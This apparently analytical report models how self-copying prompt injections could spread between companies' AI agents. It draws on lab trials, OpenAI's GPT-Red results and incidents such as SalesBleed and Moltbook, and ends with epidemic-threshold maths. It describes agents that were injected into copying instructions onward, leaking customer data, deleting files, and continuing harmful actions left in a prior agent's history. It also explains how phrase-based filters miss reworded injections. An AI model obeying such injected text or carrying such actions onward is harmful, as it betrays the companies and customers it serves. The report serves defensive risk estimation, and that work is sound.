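An instruction changes as agents retell it in their own words. In Zhang and colleagues' direct-message chains, this reduced the infection rate. But Papadopoulos and colleagues observed that a message conveying a belief could lose most of its content and still infect agents at the same rate.

Part of the difference comes from how the studies scored infections. Zhang and colleagues counted an infection only if a specific set of steps survived. In the belief chains, researchers counted an agent as infected if its files contained anything likely to spread further. They tested for the belief separately, with questions designed to bring it out. One chain began with a call for AI rights, but this disappeared over successive hops, leaving only the custom of greeting the next agent and asking it to do the same. Another began with praise for American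 technological dominance and ended with concern for the type of computer the agents ran on.

The message drifted because agents blended it with their standing instructions, which told them to be helpful, and because each retelling shifted it towards something the next agent would find easier to accept. The instructions that kept their content were mostly ones that agents copied word for word. Longer runs also showed some evidence of selection, in which changes that helped an instruction spread became more common.

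In a supply network, an instruction to leak prices might therefore still be spreading when it reaches the fifth company, but no longer cause any leaks. It might also survive intact, because email programs usually quote earlier messages in full, which copies the instruction exactly without the agents having to reproduce it. Ordinary business email would then lack one of the main natural limits present in the laboratory chains.

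### Newer models and OpenAI's GPT-Red

Most of the models in these two studies are small or old by late-2026 standards. The best evidence on newer models comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The attacker and a group of defending models trained against each other, so it had to find better attacks as their defences improved. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of indirect-injection scenarios that it had not trained on, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. A test that relies on people to invent the attacks can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

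GPT-Red also sent injections to the live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack did not spread beyond that agent, but each of these actions has an equivalent in purchasing or freight.

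OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This figure probably understates how often the model would fail against other attackers, because it had trained against this one. Direct injection is also less relevant to a cascade than indirect injection.

In June 2026, during this training, OpenAI found injections that copy themselves, as CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports. OpenAI described them in a post on 25 September. In one example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email and book a training session. The assistant did so, but its reply quoted the whole email, including the injection. In other examples, agents copied an injection into files and code comments, and one agent first deleted a folder of reports. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*,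 reports that the email and file cases used internal research versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In another case, an agent running on GPT-5.5 followed a trail of messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and reposted the injection at the end of it.

In each example, a single agent using simulated tools copies an injection, and a second agent would still have had to read the copy and do the same. The examples show that fairly recent models can complete every step of a hop on channels companies use daily, but they don't show how often this happens. OpenAI has since made self-copying one of the goals GPT-Red pursues in training, which should make later models harder to infect.

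In October OpenAI published figures for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The 2.87% of indirect injections that succeeded is the most useful published figure for a current model, but it measures only adoption, and an agent that follows an injection once may never store it or send it to anyone.

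### Agents that take over unsafe work

An agent can also pick up bad behaviour from unfinished work. Wu and colleagues tested this with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 office and technical scenarios that include refunds, software releases and medical messages. They gave each model a normal task, then a direct request to do something harmful, and finally a half-finished task in which a previous agent had been about to do the same harmful thing. In the last condition, the only new instruction was to continue. A log outside the agent's control recorded which harmful actions it carried out.

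| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The models did harm in 0 to 5% of runs on normal tasks and in 40 to 95% of runs after exposure to an unsafe history. For a version of GPT-5.5 that the researchers accessed through a third party, with the history in a slightly different format, the rate rose from 0% to 53%. An agent's good record on ordinary work therefore doesn't predict how it will act on a history that another agent has already made unsafe. Its refusal of a direct request predicts this only partly, as the GLM-5.3-Flash results show.

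The amount of history the agent saw also mattered. When Wu and colleagues cut the history off before the end, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm, mainly because it stalled or ran out of time. GLM-5.3-Flash produced six harmful outcomes with shortened histories, all when the cut left a complete action in view. An action that is ready to carry out seems to influence a model more than a long stretch of unfinished reasoning.

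Each scenario ran only once per condition, so the percentages are rough. GLM-5.3-Flash's 8 harmful runs out of 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 64%. The histories came from a model with weakened refusals, and nobody checked whether the second agent would pass the behaviour on.

These results apply mostly to handovers within a company. Under A2A, an agent sees only the task and the messages, not its partner's working history. But an invoicing agent that picks up an order record from a service agent in the same company may see notes, earlier decisions and a payment waiting for release. The contact map may therefore need higher transmission probabilities on arrows between agents within one company than on arrows between companies.

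### The rates side by side

The table brings together the figures that come closest to a transmission probability.

| Source and route | What counts | Conditions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, direct message | Agent stores the instruction, does harm and copies it onward | Five models, up to three conversations | 55% (31–96% by model) |
| Zhang and colleagues, web link | Same | Same | 51% (37–73%) |
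| Zhang and colleagues, add-on | Same | Same | 82% (53–91%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, all routes | Same | First conversation only | 46% (22–62%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, all routes | Agent copies the instruction onward | Up to three conversations | 73% (55–95%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, chain of direct messages | Next agent in the chain becomes infected | Apparently the most easily infected model | 74% per hop |
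| Papadopoulos and colleagues, chain of actions | Agent acts and stores directions to spread | Tuned instruction, stored in the sender's standing instructions | 55% per meeting |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, chain of actions | Same | Tuned instruction, stored in another of the sender's files | 17% per meeting |
| Wu and colleagues, unsafe history | Agent carries out a harmful action | Four models, 20 scenarios, one run each | 40–95% |
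| Cross, GPT-6 Sol | Agent follows an indirect injection | OpenAI's own tests | 2.87% |

The last two rows measure adoption alone, so the chance of a complete hop under the same conditions would be lower.

### Why company agents may differ

The high infection rates depend heavily on agents being able to rewrite their own standing instructions. OpenClaw allows this by default, and its optional sandbox, which discards such changes, reduced the infection rate to zero. In many company agents, only an administrator can change the standing instructions, so an injection would have to survive in an order record, a saved note or an email thread. For such agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues' 17% rate for instructions in other files is the better starting point, though an agent that opens the order record for every task will read the instruction more reliably than their agents did.

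In the trials, the infected agent also had its target's full attention. It could argue over many turns, on a channel with no other traffic and no people watching. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower rates in real use. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a busier setting, a copy of a social network for agents, where their tuning method produced no instruction that spread successfully by messages alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, other posts distracted them, and their reposts were too diluted to infect anyone. A shared inbox with hundreds of messages a day may have some of the same effect. But a supplier's agent is a known partner with a reason to write, and it may keep writing for years.

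Companies also choose different models. A business that uses a strong recent model for its supplier emails may see rates close to GPT-6 Sol's, while one that uses a small model to save money on routine mail could be much nearer to the OpenClaw results. The next company will often use a different model, which hinders an instruction tuned to a single one. Papadopoulos and colleagues tuned their instructions on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the instructions worked much better on some other models than on others.

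A narrow task gives some protection. Agents with programming work to do spread instructions less than idle ones, mainly because they focused on the work and failed to pass the instruction on. This may not apply to an agent whose work is answering email. In OpenAI's example, the assistant copied the injection while writing the reply its user had asked for, so passing it on was not a separate step that it could omit. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made Papadopoulos and colleagues' agents almost immune, which suggests that even small changes to a set-up can greatly change the rate.

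None of the trials used purchasing or freight agents exchanging ordinary business messages. The laboratory rates could be higher or lower than real ones. Default settings and undivided attention raise the laboratory rates, but a more skilful attacker or automatic quoting of emails could raise the real ones further.

### Estimating the rate for one contact

For a single arrow on the map, the estimate can start with one message. Let *a* be the chance that the receiving agent adopts an injected instruction from that message, and *s* the chance that, having adopted it, the agent goes on to send it to others. The chance of a complete infection per message is

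q = a × s

If the receiving agent runs on a model like GPT-6 Sol, *a* is 2.87%. The trials give a wide range for *s*. About 96% of the OpenClaw agents that stored the instruction later copied it onward, while only 32% of Papadopoulos and colleagues' agents tried to spread it when it was in an ordinary file. This puts *q* between about 0.9% and 2.7%.

An infected agent usually sends more than one message before somebody notices. If it sends *n* messages to the same contact and each has an independent chance *q* of infecting it, the transmission probability is

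T = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 20 messages, *T* is between 17% and 43%. If instead every message has the same wording and the receiving agent reacts the same way each time, messages after the first make no difference and *T* stays between 0.9% and 2.7%. The retries on OpenClaw suggest that *T* lies between these extremes. How long an agent stays infected, and how much it writes in that time, can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

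A company can measure *a* and *s* on a copy of its own agent that has the same settings and tools but no outside connections. The company sends the copy ordinary business messages containing a harmless marked line, as in the hinge example, and records separately whether the agent reads the line, follows it, stores it and sends it on. It should also count outgoing messages that contain the line even though the agent ignored it.

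Detecting rare infections takes many runs. If 20 runs produce no infection, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without an infection. Even then, the result applies only to the exact injected wording the company tested. An attacker who keeps adjusting the wording will do better, so the measured rate is a minimum.

Until a company has its own results, it could use three values of *T* in its calculations. A value of 2% suits a strong recent model when repeated messages add little. A value of 20% suits the same model when an infected partner sends it many messages over several weeks. A value of 55% suits an older or smaller model with default settings, and matches the OpenClaw average for direct messages. These values apply only to contacts where an agent reads free text, and *T* is zero for all others.

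## Checking the estimate against incidents outside the laboratory

Real incidents rarely yield a transmission probability, because nobody knows how many agents read the injected text and ignored it. They do show how many of the four steps of a hop (arrival, adoption, storage and onward sending) injections have completed in agents that people use. The incidents below are roughly in order of that number.

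### Injected posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style social network where AI agents post and comment. It opened in late January 2026, and many of its agents run on OpenClaw, the software used in the AgentWorm trials. In *Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) examined 19,802 posts from the site's first few days and found that 506 (2.6%) contained instructions aimed at agents.

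In a larger count that runs to 13 February, Cheong, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used a language model to sort 228,684 posts, and a security expert reviewed the ones it flagged as malicious. They classed 3,378 posts, about 1.5%, as malicious. That category includes scams and harmful software as well as injections, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

A few senders produced much of this material. On 31 January two accounts, probably run by one person, published 7,179 spam posts. Of these, 1,884 carried an injection, and 1,018 of those appeared within one minute. Someone who only counted posts could mistake this repeated posting of the same text for an instruction spreading from agent to agent.

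The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* goes further and attributes most of the injection activity that researchers saw to one malicious actor. Riegler and Gautam's figures fit this claim for comments but not for posts. One account wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained commands, but the busiest account wrote only 60 of the 506 posts that did.

Neither count measured whether any agent obeyed. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes posts meant to make agents hand over cryptocurrency. Zenity, a security company, could not confirm that any succeeded. Some agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments.

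*Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes a test that Zenity then ran itself on the live site. Its researchers published posts with a harmless link and recorded who opened it. In less than a week they logged visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. This shows arrival and a mild form of adoption, since a browsing agent may open a link anyway. It doesn't give a rate, because Zenity couldn't tell how many agents had seen the posts. New posts stayed in view for about ten minutes at most, while agents on the default schedule checked the site every half hour, so most of them probably missed any given post. An email to an orders address is less likely to be missed, because it stays in the inbox until somebody deals with it.

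Other accounts later published variations on Zenity's posts, which is the closest the Moltbook evidence comes to onward sending. Zenity doesn't report whether the variations kept the link, or whether agents wrote them without human help. People may have written some of them. According to Fortune (2026), the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI.

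### Add-ons and website guidance files

OpenClaw agents gain new abilities from add-ons, which anyone can publish on the ClawHub marketplace. Estimates of how many were malicious in early 2026 vary widely. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an early February estimate by Bitdefender that about 17% of the add-ons it analysed were malicious. Another company, Koi Security, documented 341 malicious add-ons, and Trend Micro confirmed that some distributed a program that steals data from Macs. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, classed 49 of 2,556 add-ons (1.9%) as likely malicious. Differences in samples and criteria probably explain most of the gap.

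These figures all count add-ons on offer, not agents that installed one. According to Unit 42, a malicious add-on can use an agent's files and logged-in accounts, which would presumably let it write to the owner's contacts. None of these reports describes infected agents recommending add-ons to other agents, the way they did in the AgentWorm trials. Victims got the add-ons from one central source, as they did with the postmark-mcp package.

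A test by researchers at Pandex provides the clearest evidence that large companies' agents act on outside text. Many software companies publish a guidance file on their websites that tells visiting agents how to install and use a product. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 outdated or wrong references, some to software names or web addresses that anybody could claim. The researchers put their own harmless code at such names and addresses. The first agent ran it within four minutes, and others, including agents at Fortune 500 companies, ran it later.

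The website owners had written the instructions for agents, so this was not quite a prompt injection. The agents were right to treat the instructions as guidance, and their mistake was to run whatever the reference now led to. Nothing in the test made an agent pass anything on. But a similar problem could arise in trade, where a customer's agent follows a supplier's onboarding instructions, which may go out of date just as easily.

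### A web form that steered Salesforce's agents

The incident most like a message between trading partners involves Agentforce, the agent system sold by the business-software company Salesforce. Salesforce customers can put an enquiry form on their website that sends whatever a visitor types straight into their customer database. Zenity found that an instruction typed into the form could take over the company's agent when it later handled the enquiry, and published the flaws on 24 September 2026 under the name SalesBleed.

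In Zenity's tests, the agent looked up other customers' details, such as company names and deal sizes, and sent them to an outside server. The attacker needed no login, and no employee had to click on anything (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). The attacker could also make the agent post phishing messages in the company's own Slack channels (三村, 2026, *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*). No published evidence suggests that anyone used the flaws in a real attack.

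In SalesBleed, arrival came first, then storage, then adoption. The form saved the injected text in the database before any agent had read it, and the text had no effect until an agent opened the record. The hidden line in the hinge example was also stored in a record, the distributor's order record, but an infected agent had put it there. A company that checks only its agents' memory for stored instructions would miss both.

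The fourth step was only half complete. The Slack messages reached new readers under the agent's name, but they were meant to lure employees and did not contain the original instruction. If they had contained it and another agent had been reading the channel, the instruction would have spread between agents, though only within one company.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes ForcedLeak, a 2025 flaw that also let an instruction in the same form extract customer data. Salesforce responded by restricting the web addresses to which the agent could send data, but SalesBleed got around that restriction. 三村 points out that the restriction was never designed to stop prompt injection itself. It blocked one consequence of an injection but left the agent as easy to steer as before. Salesforce fixed SalesBleed in August 2026, and by 21 September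 it had also made agents ask the user before posting to Slack.

### A worm that did cross between organisations

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the public library from which programmers download JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to other packages the developer maintained, and so reached everyone who installed those. It infected hundreds of packages from many organisations.

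Shai-Hulud completed the equivalent of all four steps. An injected instruction is less reliable at the adoption step, because a model may not follow it, whereas a computer runs installed code every time. But it has an advantage at the last step, because an infected agent already writes to partners from its company's own account. Shai-Hulud needed stolen keys before it could publish under a trusted name.

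Text can also pass between agents without an attack. In 2026, OpenAI agents exchanged strategies through shared public pages. This was not an injection, because nobody had planted an instruction for the agents to mistake for part of their task.

| Incident | Arrival | Adoption | Storage | Onward sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected posts on Moltbook, early 2026 | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
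| Pandex's guidance-file test, 2026 | Yes | Yes, though the guidance was genuine | Not reported | None reported |
| Zenity's link test on Moltbook, 2026 | Yes | Yes, in a mild form | Not measured | Possibly, as variations on the posts |
| Malicious OpenClaw add-ons, early 2026 | Yes | Number of installations unknown | Yes, once installed | None reported |
| SalesBleed, 2026 | Yes | Yes, in tests | Yes, before adoption | Messages to staff, without the instruction |
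| Shai-Hulud worm, 2025 | Yes, as code | Not needed | Yes | Yes, between organisations |

### Has a cascade between companies happened?

None of these incidents was an instruction cascade between companies, and there appears to be no public report of a confirmed one as of early December 2026. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, published in August, the security writer Miessler (2026) still treated such an attack as a future event. The self-copying injections that OpenAI described in September involved single agents with simulated tools.

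There are two main explanations for this. Cascades may be very rare, or they may happen without anyone noticing.

The best evidence that injections are rare is a survey of the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Many came from website owners who wanted to keep automated readers from copying their content. In a larger collection of 15,387 injections, only 13 tried to extract data, and the six purposes the paper identified did not include self-copying.

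These injections also seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. The highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that read the page as plain text. When the models could see the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Injections succeeded more often against GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests, probably because those attacks were much stronger. Most injections on the web are crude, and nearly all of them use one of a few stock wordings, so the survey is better evidence of what careless attackers achieve than of what a determined one could.

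The web survey may also be a poor guide to business email. Injections were roughly 3,000 times as common among Moltbook's early posts as among web pages, presumably because everybody knew agents would read the posts. Attackers who learn that a company's agents read its orders mailbox have the same reason to send injections there.

There is also good evidence that detection is poor. Security researchers, not the affected companies, found both Agentforce flaws. Pandex discovered that somebody had already used the guidance-file trick to distribute real malware. Khodayari and colleagues could find only injections that matched one of about 4,000 known phrases, and a company that filters its mail by known phrases would also miss injections worded differently. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) warns that agents running inside hosted business software can escape inspection at the company's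 network gateway, where many security tools operate.

A cascade would be harder to recognise than any of these incidents. Each company would see only a strange email or two from a familiar partner, and if the instruction had lost its harmful part along the way, there would be no damage to investigate. Researchers could trace Shai-Hulud because it left copies of itself in a public software library, but a cascade's copies would be in private mailboxes and leave no public trail.

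Still, a large outbreak would probably be reported even if detection were poor. Suppose each infected company has only a 2% chance of noticing the instruction and making it public. A cascade would then go unreported 82% of the time if it passed through 10 companies, 13% if it passed through 100, and less than 2% if it passed through 200. This assumes that companies notice independently. In practice they may all miss the same well-disguised instruction, so the real chance that none of them reports it is higher. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against large, conspicuous cascades, but almost no evidence against short ones that crossed two or three companies.

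For large cascades, rarity is the better explanation, and the main reason is probably that few companies' agents exchange free text. Suppose one trading partner in ten has an agent that could both read and pass on an instruction. On a route from an infected company to a second and then a third, both of the later companies would have such agents in only 1% of cases. With a 55% chance of transmission at each step, the instruction would infect both on about 0.3% of routes. If every partner had such an agent, it would infect both on about 30% of routes.

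So the absence of cascades doesn't show that agents resist injections well, and it gives no reason to lower any of the three values of *T*. Cascades could start even if the agents don't change. Miessler suspects that attackers are already collecting addresses and waiting until enough of them have an AI reading the mail, and he expects that an attack that used stolen passwords sparingly could go unnoticed for months.

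## Calculating whether an outbreak grows or dies out

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes early in an outbreak. If R is above 1, each round of infections tends to be larger than the last. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink and the outbreak dies out, even if the instruction has already passed from one company to another. Epidemiology provides the mathematics for calculating R from the transmission probabilities and the contact network.

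### From diseases to computer viruses

*Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008) summarises a 1991 model by Kephart and White, who were among the first to apply epidemic models to computer viruses. In this model, an infected computer infects each of its contacts at a rate β and recovers at a rate δ. If β is 0.02 a day, an infected computer has about a 2% chance of infecting any one contact each day. If δ is 0.15 a day, an infection lasts about a week on average.

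Suppose that every computer has k contacts, and that I of the N computers are infected. The number of infected computers then changes at the rate

βkI(1 − I/N) − δI

The first part counts new infections, which slow down as fewer healthy computers remain. The second part counts recoveries. At the start of an outbreak almost every computer is healthy, so the bracket is close to 1, and the outbreak grows only if βk is larger than δ, which is the same as β/δ being larger than 1/k. The value 1/k is called the epidemic threshold.

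In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White analysed incidents in a large, stable population of PCs and found that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared, partly because many spread too weakly to pass the threshold. Those that did spread grew more slowly than the basic model predicts, which Kephart and White attributed to people exchanging software mostly within small circles. Companies also deal mostly with regular partners, so an instruction cascade could grow more slowly than the model predicts too.

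### Recovery with and without immunity

In the SIS version of the model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), a recovered agent can catch the same infection again, as people can with flu. In the SIR version (susceptible, infected, removed), a recovered agent becomes immune, as people do after mumps.

Whether a company's agent can be infected again depends on how someone cleans it. If an administrator deletes the injected instruction from the agent's files and restarts it, the next email containing the same text can infect it again. If the company also blocks that text, or switches to a model that ignores it, the agent is immune, at least until a reworded version arrives. Many outbreaks would probably involve both kinds of cleanup.

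Recovery in either model almost always means a person or other software has intervened. The infected OpenClaw agents never cleaned themselves, so δ for agents like those depends entirely on how quickly someone else finds the instruction.

If agents can be reinfected, an outbreak above the threshold can settle at a steady level and last for years. If they become immune after recovering, the outbreak always ends because it runs out of agents to infect, but it may infect a large share of them first. The threshold is the same in both cases. Chakrabarti and colleagues had only conjectured this for the model with immunity, but *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) proved it with a general theorem that covers all the standard models of virus spread.

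### Deriving the threshold for any network

Kephart and White derived their threshold by assuming that everyone has about the same number of contacts, which is badly wrong for trade. Wang and colleagues removed this assumption in 2003, and the 2008 paper presents their work more fully.

Let *p* be the probability that a given agent is infected today. While infections are still rare, the probability that it is infected tomorrow is approximately

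(1 − δ) × *p* + β × (the sum of its contacts' probabilities)

The first term covers an agent that was already infected and hasn't recovered. The second covers a new infection from any of its contacts. The approximation counts some infections twice, for example when two contacts infect the same agent on the same day. It therefore slightly overstates the spread and cannot make a growing outbreak appear to be dying out.

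Each agent has one such equation, and the sums link the equations. The important quantity is how fast the whole set of probabilities grows when the equations are applied day after day, which depends on the network's largest eigenvalue, written λ. This eigenvalue can be defined by giving every member of the network a number, then replacing each number with the sum of its contacts' numbers. For one particular choice of positive numbers, this multiplies all of them by the same factor, which is λ.

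The 45-member example network shows how this works. Give each supplier the number 1, each buyer 2.5 and the freight platform 5.

- A supplier's contacts are two buyers and the platform, which add up to 2 × 2.5 + 5 = 10.
- A buyer's contacts are 20 suppliers and the platform, which add up to 20 + 5 = 25.
- The platform's contacts are four buyers and 40 suppliers, which add up to 10 + 40 = 50.

Every number has grown tenfold, so λ is 10. The numbers also measure how much an infection at each member contributes to early growth. An infection at the platform contributes five times as much as one at a supplier.

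If the infection probabilities are in these proportions, the sum over an agent's contacts is λ times its own probability. Each day therefore multiplies every probability by

1 − δ + βλ

The outbreak shrinks if this is below 1, which means that βλ is below δ, or

β/δ < 1/λ

Below this threshold, the infection dies out exponentially, however many agents were infected at the start. Above it, an outbreak may still end early by chance, especially if it begins with one agent. In the model with reinfection, the infection would eventually die out by chance in any finite network, but this could take longer than the age of the universe.

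Chakrabarti and colleagues' model treats contacts as being infected independently of one another. This isn't quite true, because an infected agent has often just caught the instruction from one of its contacts or passed it on to another, and some attempts are wasted on agents that are already infected. The instruction therefore spreads somewhat more slowly than the formula predicts. Another team later found the same threshold for rapid extinction without assuming independence, so a result below the threshold is more dependable than one just above it.

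Chakrabarti and colleagues tested the threshold by simulating outbreaks on six networks, with 100 runs on each. The network closest to business mail contained 33,696 email addresses from the collapsed energy company Enron, with a link between any two that had exchanged at least one email. Its largest eigenvalue is 118, so the threshold is about 0.008. Kephart and White's formula gives 0.047, which is more than five times too high. On all six networks, infections died out below the eigenvalue threshold and persisted above it.

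### The example network with and without the platform

Without the freight platform, each buyer has 20 contacts and each supplier has two, so the largest eigenvalue is √(20 × 2) = √40, or about 6.3. Adding the platform raises the eigenvalue to 10, which lowers the threshold for β/δ from 0.16 to 0.10.

Simpler formulas give quite different answers.

| Formula for the threshold | Without the platform | With the platform |
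|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ average number of contacts | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Average number of contacts ÷ average of its square | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1 ÷ largest eigenvalue | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The first formula leaves out hubs, so it underestimates the risk of an outbreak. The second includes hubs but leaves out who is linked to whom, and here it overestimates the risk.

At the rates given earlier, β is 0.02 a day and δ is 0.15 a day, so β/δ is 0.13. The expected number of infections shrinks by about 2% a day without the platform but grows by 5% a day with it, doubling in two weeks, even though no company has changed its agent or responds more slowly. The formula based on average contacts would predict that the outbreak dies out in both cases.

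The transmission probability *T* is easier to estimate than β. In this model it depends only on the two rates:

T = β/(β + δ)

When *T* is low, it is nearly equal to β/δ. Multiplying β/δ by the largest eigenvalue gives R for the whole network. The table shows R for the three values of *T* suggested by the laboratory trials, assuming that every contact has the same *T* in both directions.

| Transmission probability | β/δ | R without the platform | R with the platform |
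|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 7.7 | 12 |

With or without the platform, the outbreak dies out when *T* is 2% and can grow when *T* is 20% or 55%. The platform determines whether it can grow only if *T* is between about 9% and 14%. The high values of R include repeated infections of the same contacts, since a supplier with three contacts can't infect 12 others. These values should be read only as far above 1.

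So in this small network, the choice between a strong recent model and a weak one matters more than whether the platform is present. This may not hold in a larger network.

### What very large hubs do to the threshold

A network of one hub linked to *d* contacts, with no other links, has a largest eigenvalue of √d. Adding links cannot lower the eigenvalue, so any network that contains such a hub has a threshold of 1/√d or lower. If an Italian company had 633 business customers, enough to put it in the top 1%, and all of them exchanged free text with it through agents, the network's threshold would be at most 0.04.

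If a platform's agent has about 2,400 contacts and can be reinfected, a strong recent model with a *T* of about 2% would no longer guarantee that an outbreak dies out, because √2,400 × 0.0204 is roughly 1. If the agent becomes immune after its first infection, it infects about 48 companies and the outbreak ends there, unless those companies also exchange messages with one another.

*Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) extends this reasoning to networks in which a few members have very many contacts and the largest hub grows with the network. The threshold disappeared both in the paper's equations and in its simulations of up to 8.5 million members. In a large enough network of this type, an infection can persist however weakly it spreads, because some hub is always big enough to keep it going.

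This is less alarming than it sounds, because a weak infection persists in only a tiny share of the network. In their model, where every member has at least three contacts, the infected share is roughly

2 × e^(−1/(3β/δ))

This is about 7% when β/δ is 0.1 and 0.25% when β/δ is 0.05. At 0.02 it is about one member in nine million, so the infection would die out in a network the size of Italy's, which has 1.6 million companies. The threshold is absent only in infinitely large networks, so any real network has one, though it may be very low.

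Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wanted to explain why some computer viruses persisted for months while infecting very few computers at any one time. In records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000, most vanished within two months, but the survivors declined slowly, with typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software usually recognised a new virus within days or weeks. The model with large hubs predicts this low-level persistence, assuming that users are no more careful after a clean-up than before, so that computers can be reinfected. An injected instruction could likewise linger among companies that clean their agents and change nothing else, long after everyone else has blocked it.

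### When transmission differs by direction

In trade, an instruction will often pass more easily one way along a link than the other, though the calculations so far assume no difference. A buyer may send its orders in fixed fields with one short remarks box, while its suppliers answer with long free-text emails. The next example leaves out the platform and assumes a transmission probability of 0.05 from buyer to supplier and 0.4 from supplier to buyer.

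An infected buyer has 20 suppliers and infects 20 × 0.05 = 1 of them on average. An infected supplier has two buyers and infects 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of them. Two hops, from supplier to buyer and on to other suppliers, multiply the number of infections by 0.8. R per hop is therefore

√(20 × 0.05 × 2 × 0.4) = √0.8 ≈ 0.89

R is below 1, so the outbreak dies out. Averaging the two transmission probabilities first would give 0.225 and an R of 1.4, which wrongly predicts growth. The probabilities multiply along a route, so a low value in one direction compensates for a high one in the other. Halving either of them reduces R to 0.63. A buyer that can't control what its suppliers send can therefore reduce R just as much by restricting what it sends to them.

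Wu and colleagues give the general method, which is standard in epidemiology. It divides the agents into types, which could be buyers and suppliers, or agents running on different models. A table has a row and a column for each type, and each entry is the average number of agents of one type that an infected agent of another type infects. R is the largest eigenvalue of this table.

An outbreak with R below 1 can still infect several companies before it dies out. If it starts at a supplier, the expected numbers of infections in successive rounds are 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.64, 0.64 and so on, alternating between suppliers and buyers. These add up to 9, so the outbreak reaches about nine companies on average. Wu and colleagues' formula for the expected size of an outbreak gives the same total.

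That figure comes from a branching approximation, which treats every infection as if it had a fresh set of contacts. It therefore allows a supplier to infect the buyer it caught the instruction from. This is possible once the buyer has recovered, unless recovery makes it immune. With immunity, each newly infected supplier has only one other buyer to infect, while each newly infected buyer has 19 other suppliers. The average then falls to about 3.5 companies, including the first.

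Neither average describes a typical outbreak. The first supplier has a 36% chance of infecting neither of its buyers, which would end the outbreak at once. Other outbreaks spread well beyond the average because one infected buyer is in contact with 20 suppliers. A company that prepares for the average case will do more than it needs to most of the time, but will occasionally be badly underprepared.

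The platform's agent could also bring this network to the threshold above which an outbreak grows. Suppose its transmission probability with every company is only 0.05 in both directions. It is unlikely to catch the instruction from any one company, but once infected it infects 44 × 0.05 = 2.2 companies on average. Including it in the table raises R from 0.89 to exactly 1.

### AgentWorm's projection of 95% infected

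In the AgentWorm paper, Zhang and colleagues used the success rates from their OpenClaw trials to project how an infection would spread among 40,000 agents, roughly the number in use. In each cycle, every agent meets five others, and people clean up 5% of the infected agents. Cleaned agents can be reinfected.

An infected agent with five contacts infects 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 others per cycle if all agents run on Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models, and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 if they run on Minimax-M2.5, the least resistant. Zhang and colleagues call these numbers R, but each is the number of new infections in a single cycle and leaves out recovery. If 5% of infected agents are cleaned up each cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, and the ratio of infection to recovery in their model is between 21 and 32.

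The long-run infected share follows from Kephart and White's equation once the figures per cycle have been converted into continuous rates. If *r* is the number of new infections per cycle and *c* is the share of infected agents cleaned up per cycle, the infected share is

1 − [−ln(1 − c)] / ln(1 + r)

The share is 1 − 0.051/1.10, or about 95%, for Kimi-K2.5 and 97% for Minimax-M2.5. If people clean up half of all infected agents in every cycle, the shares fall to 37% and 58%.

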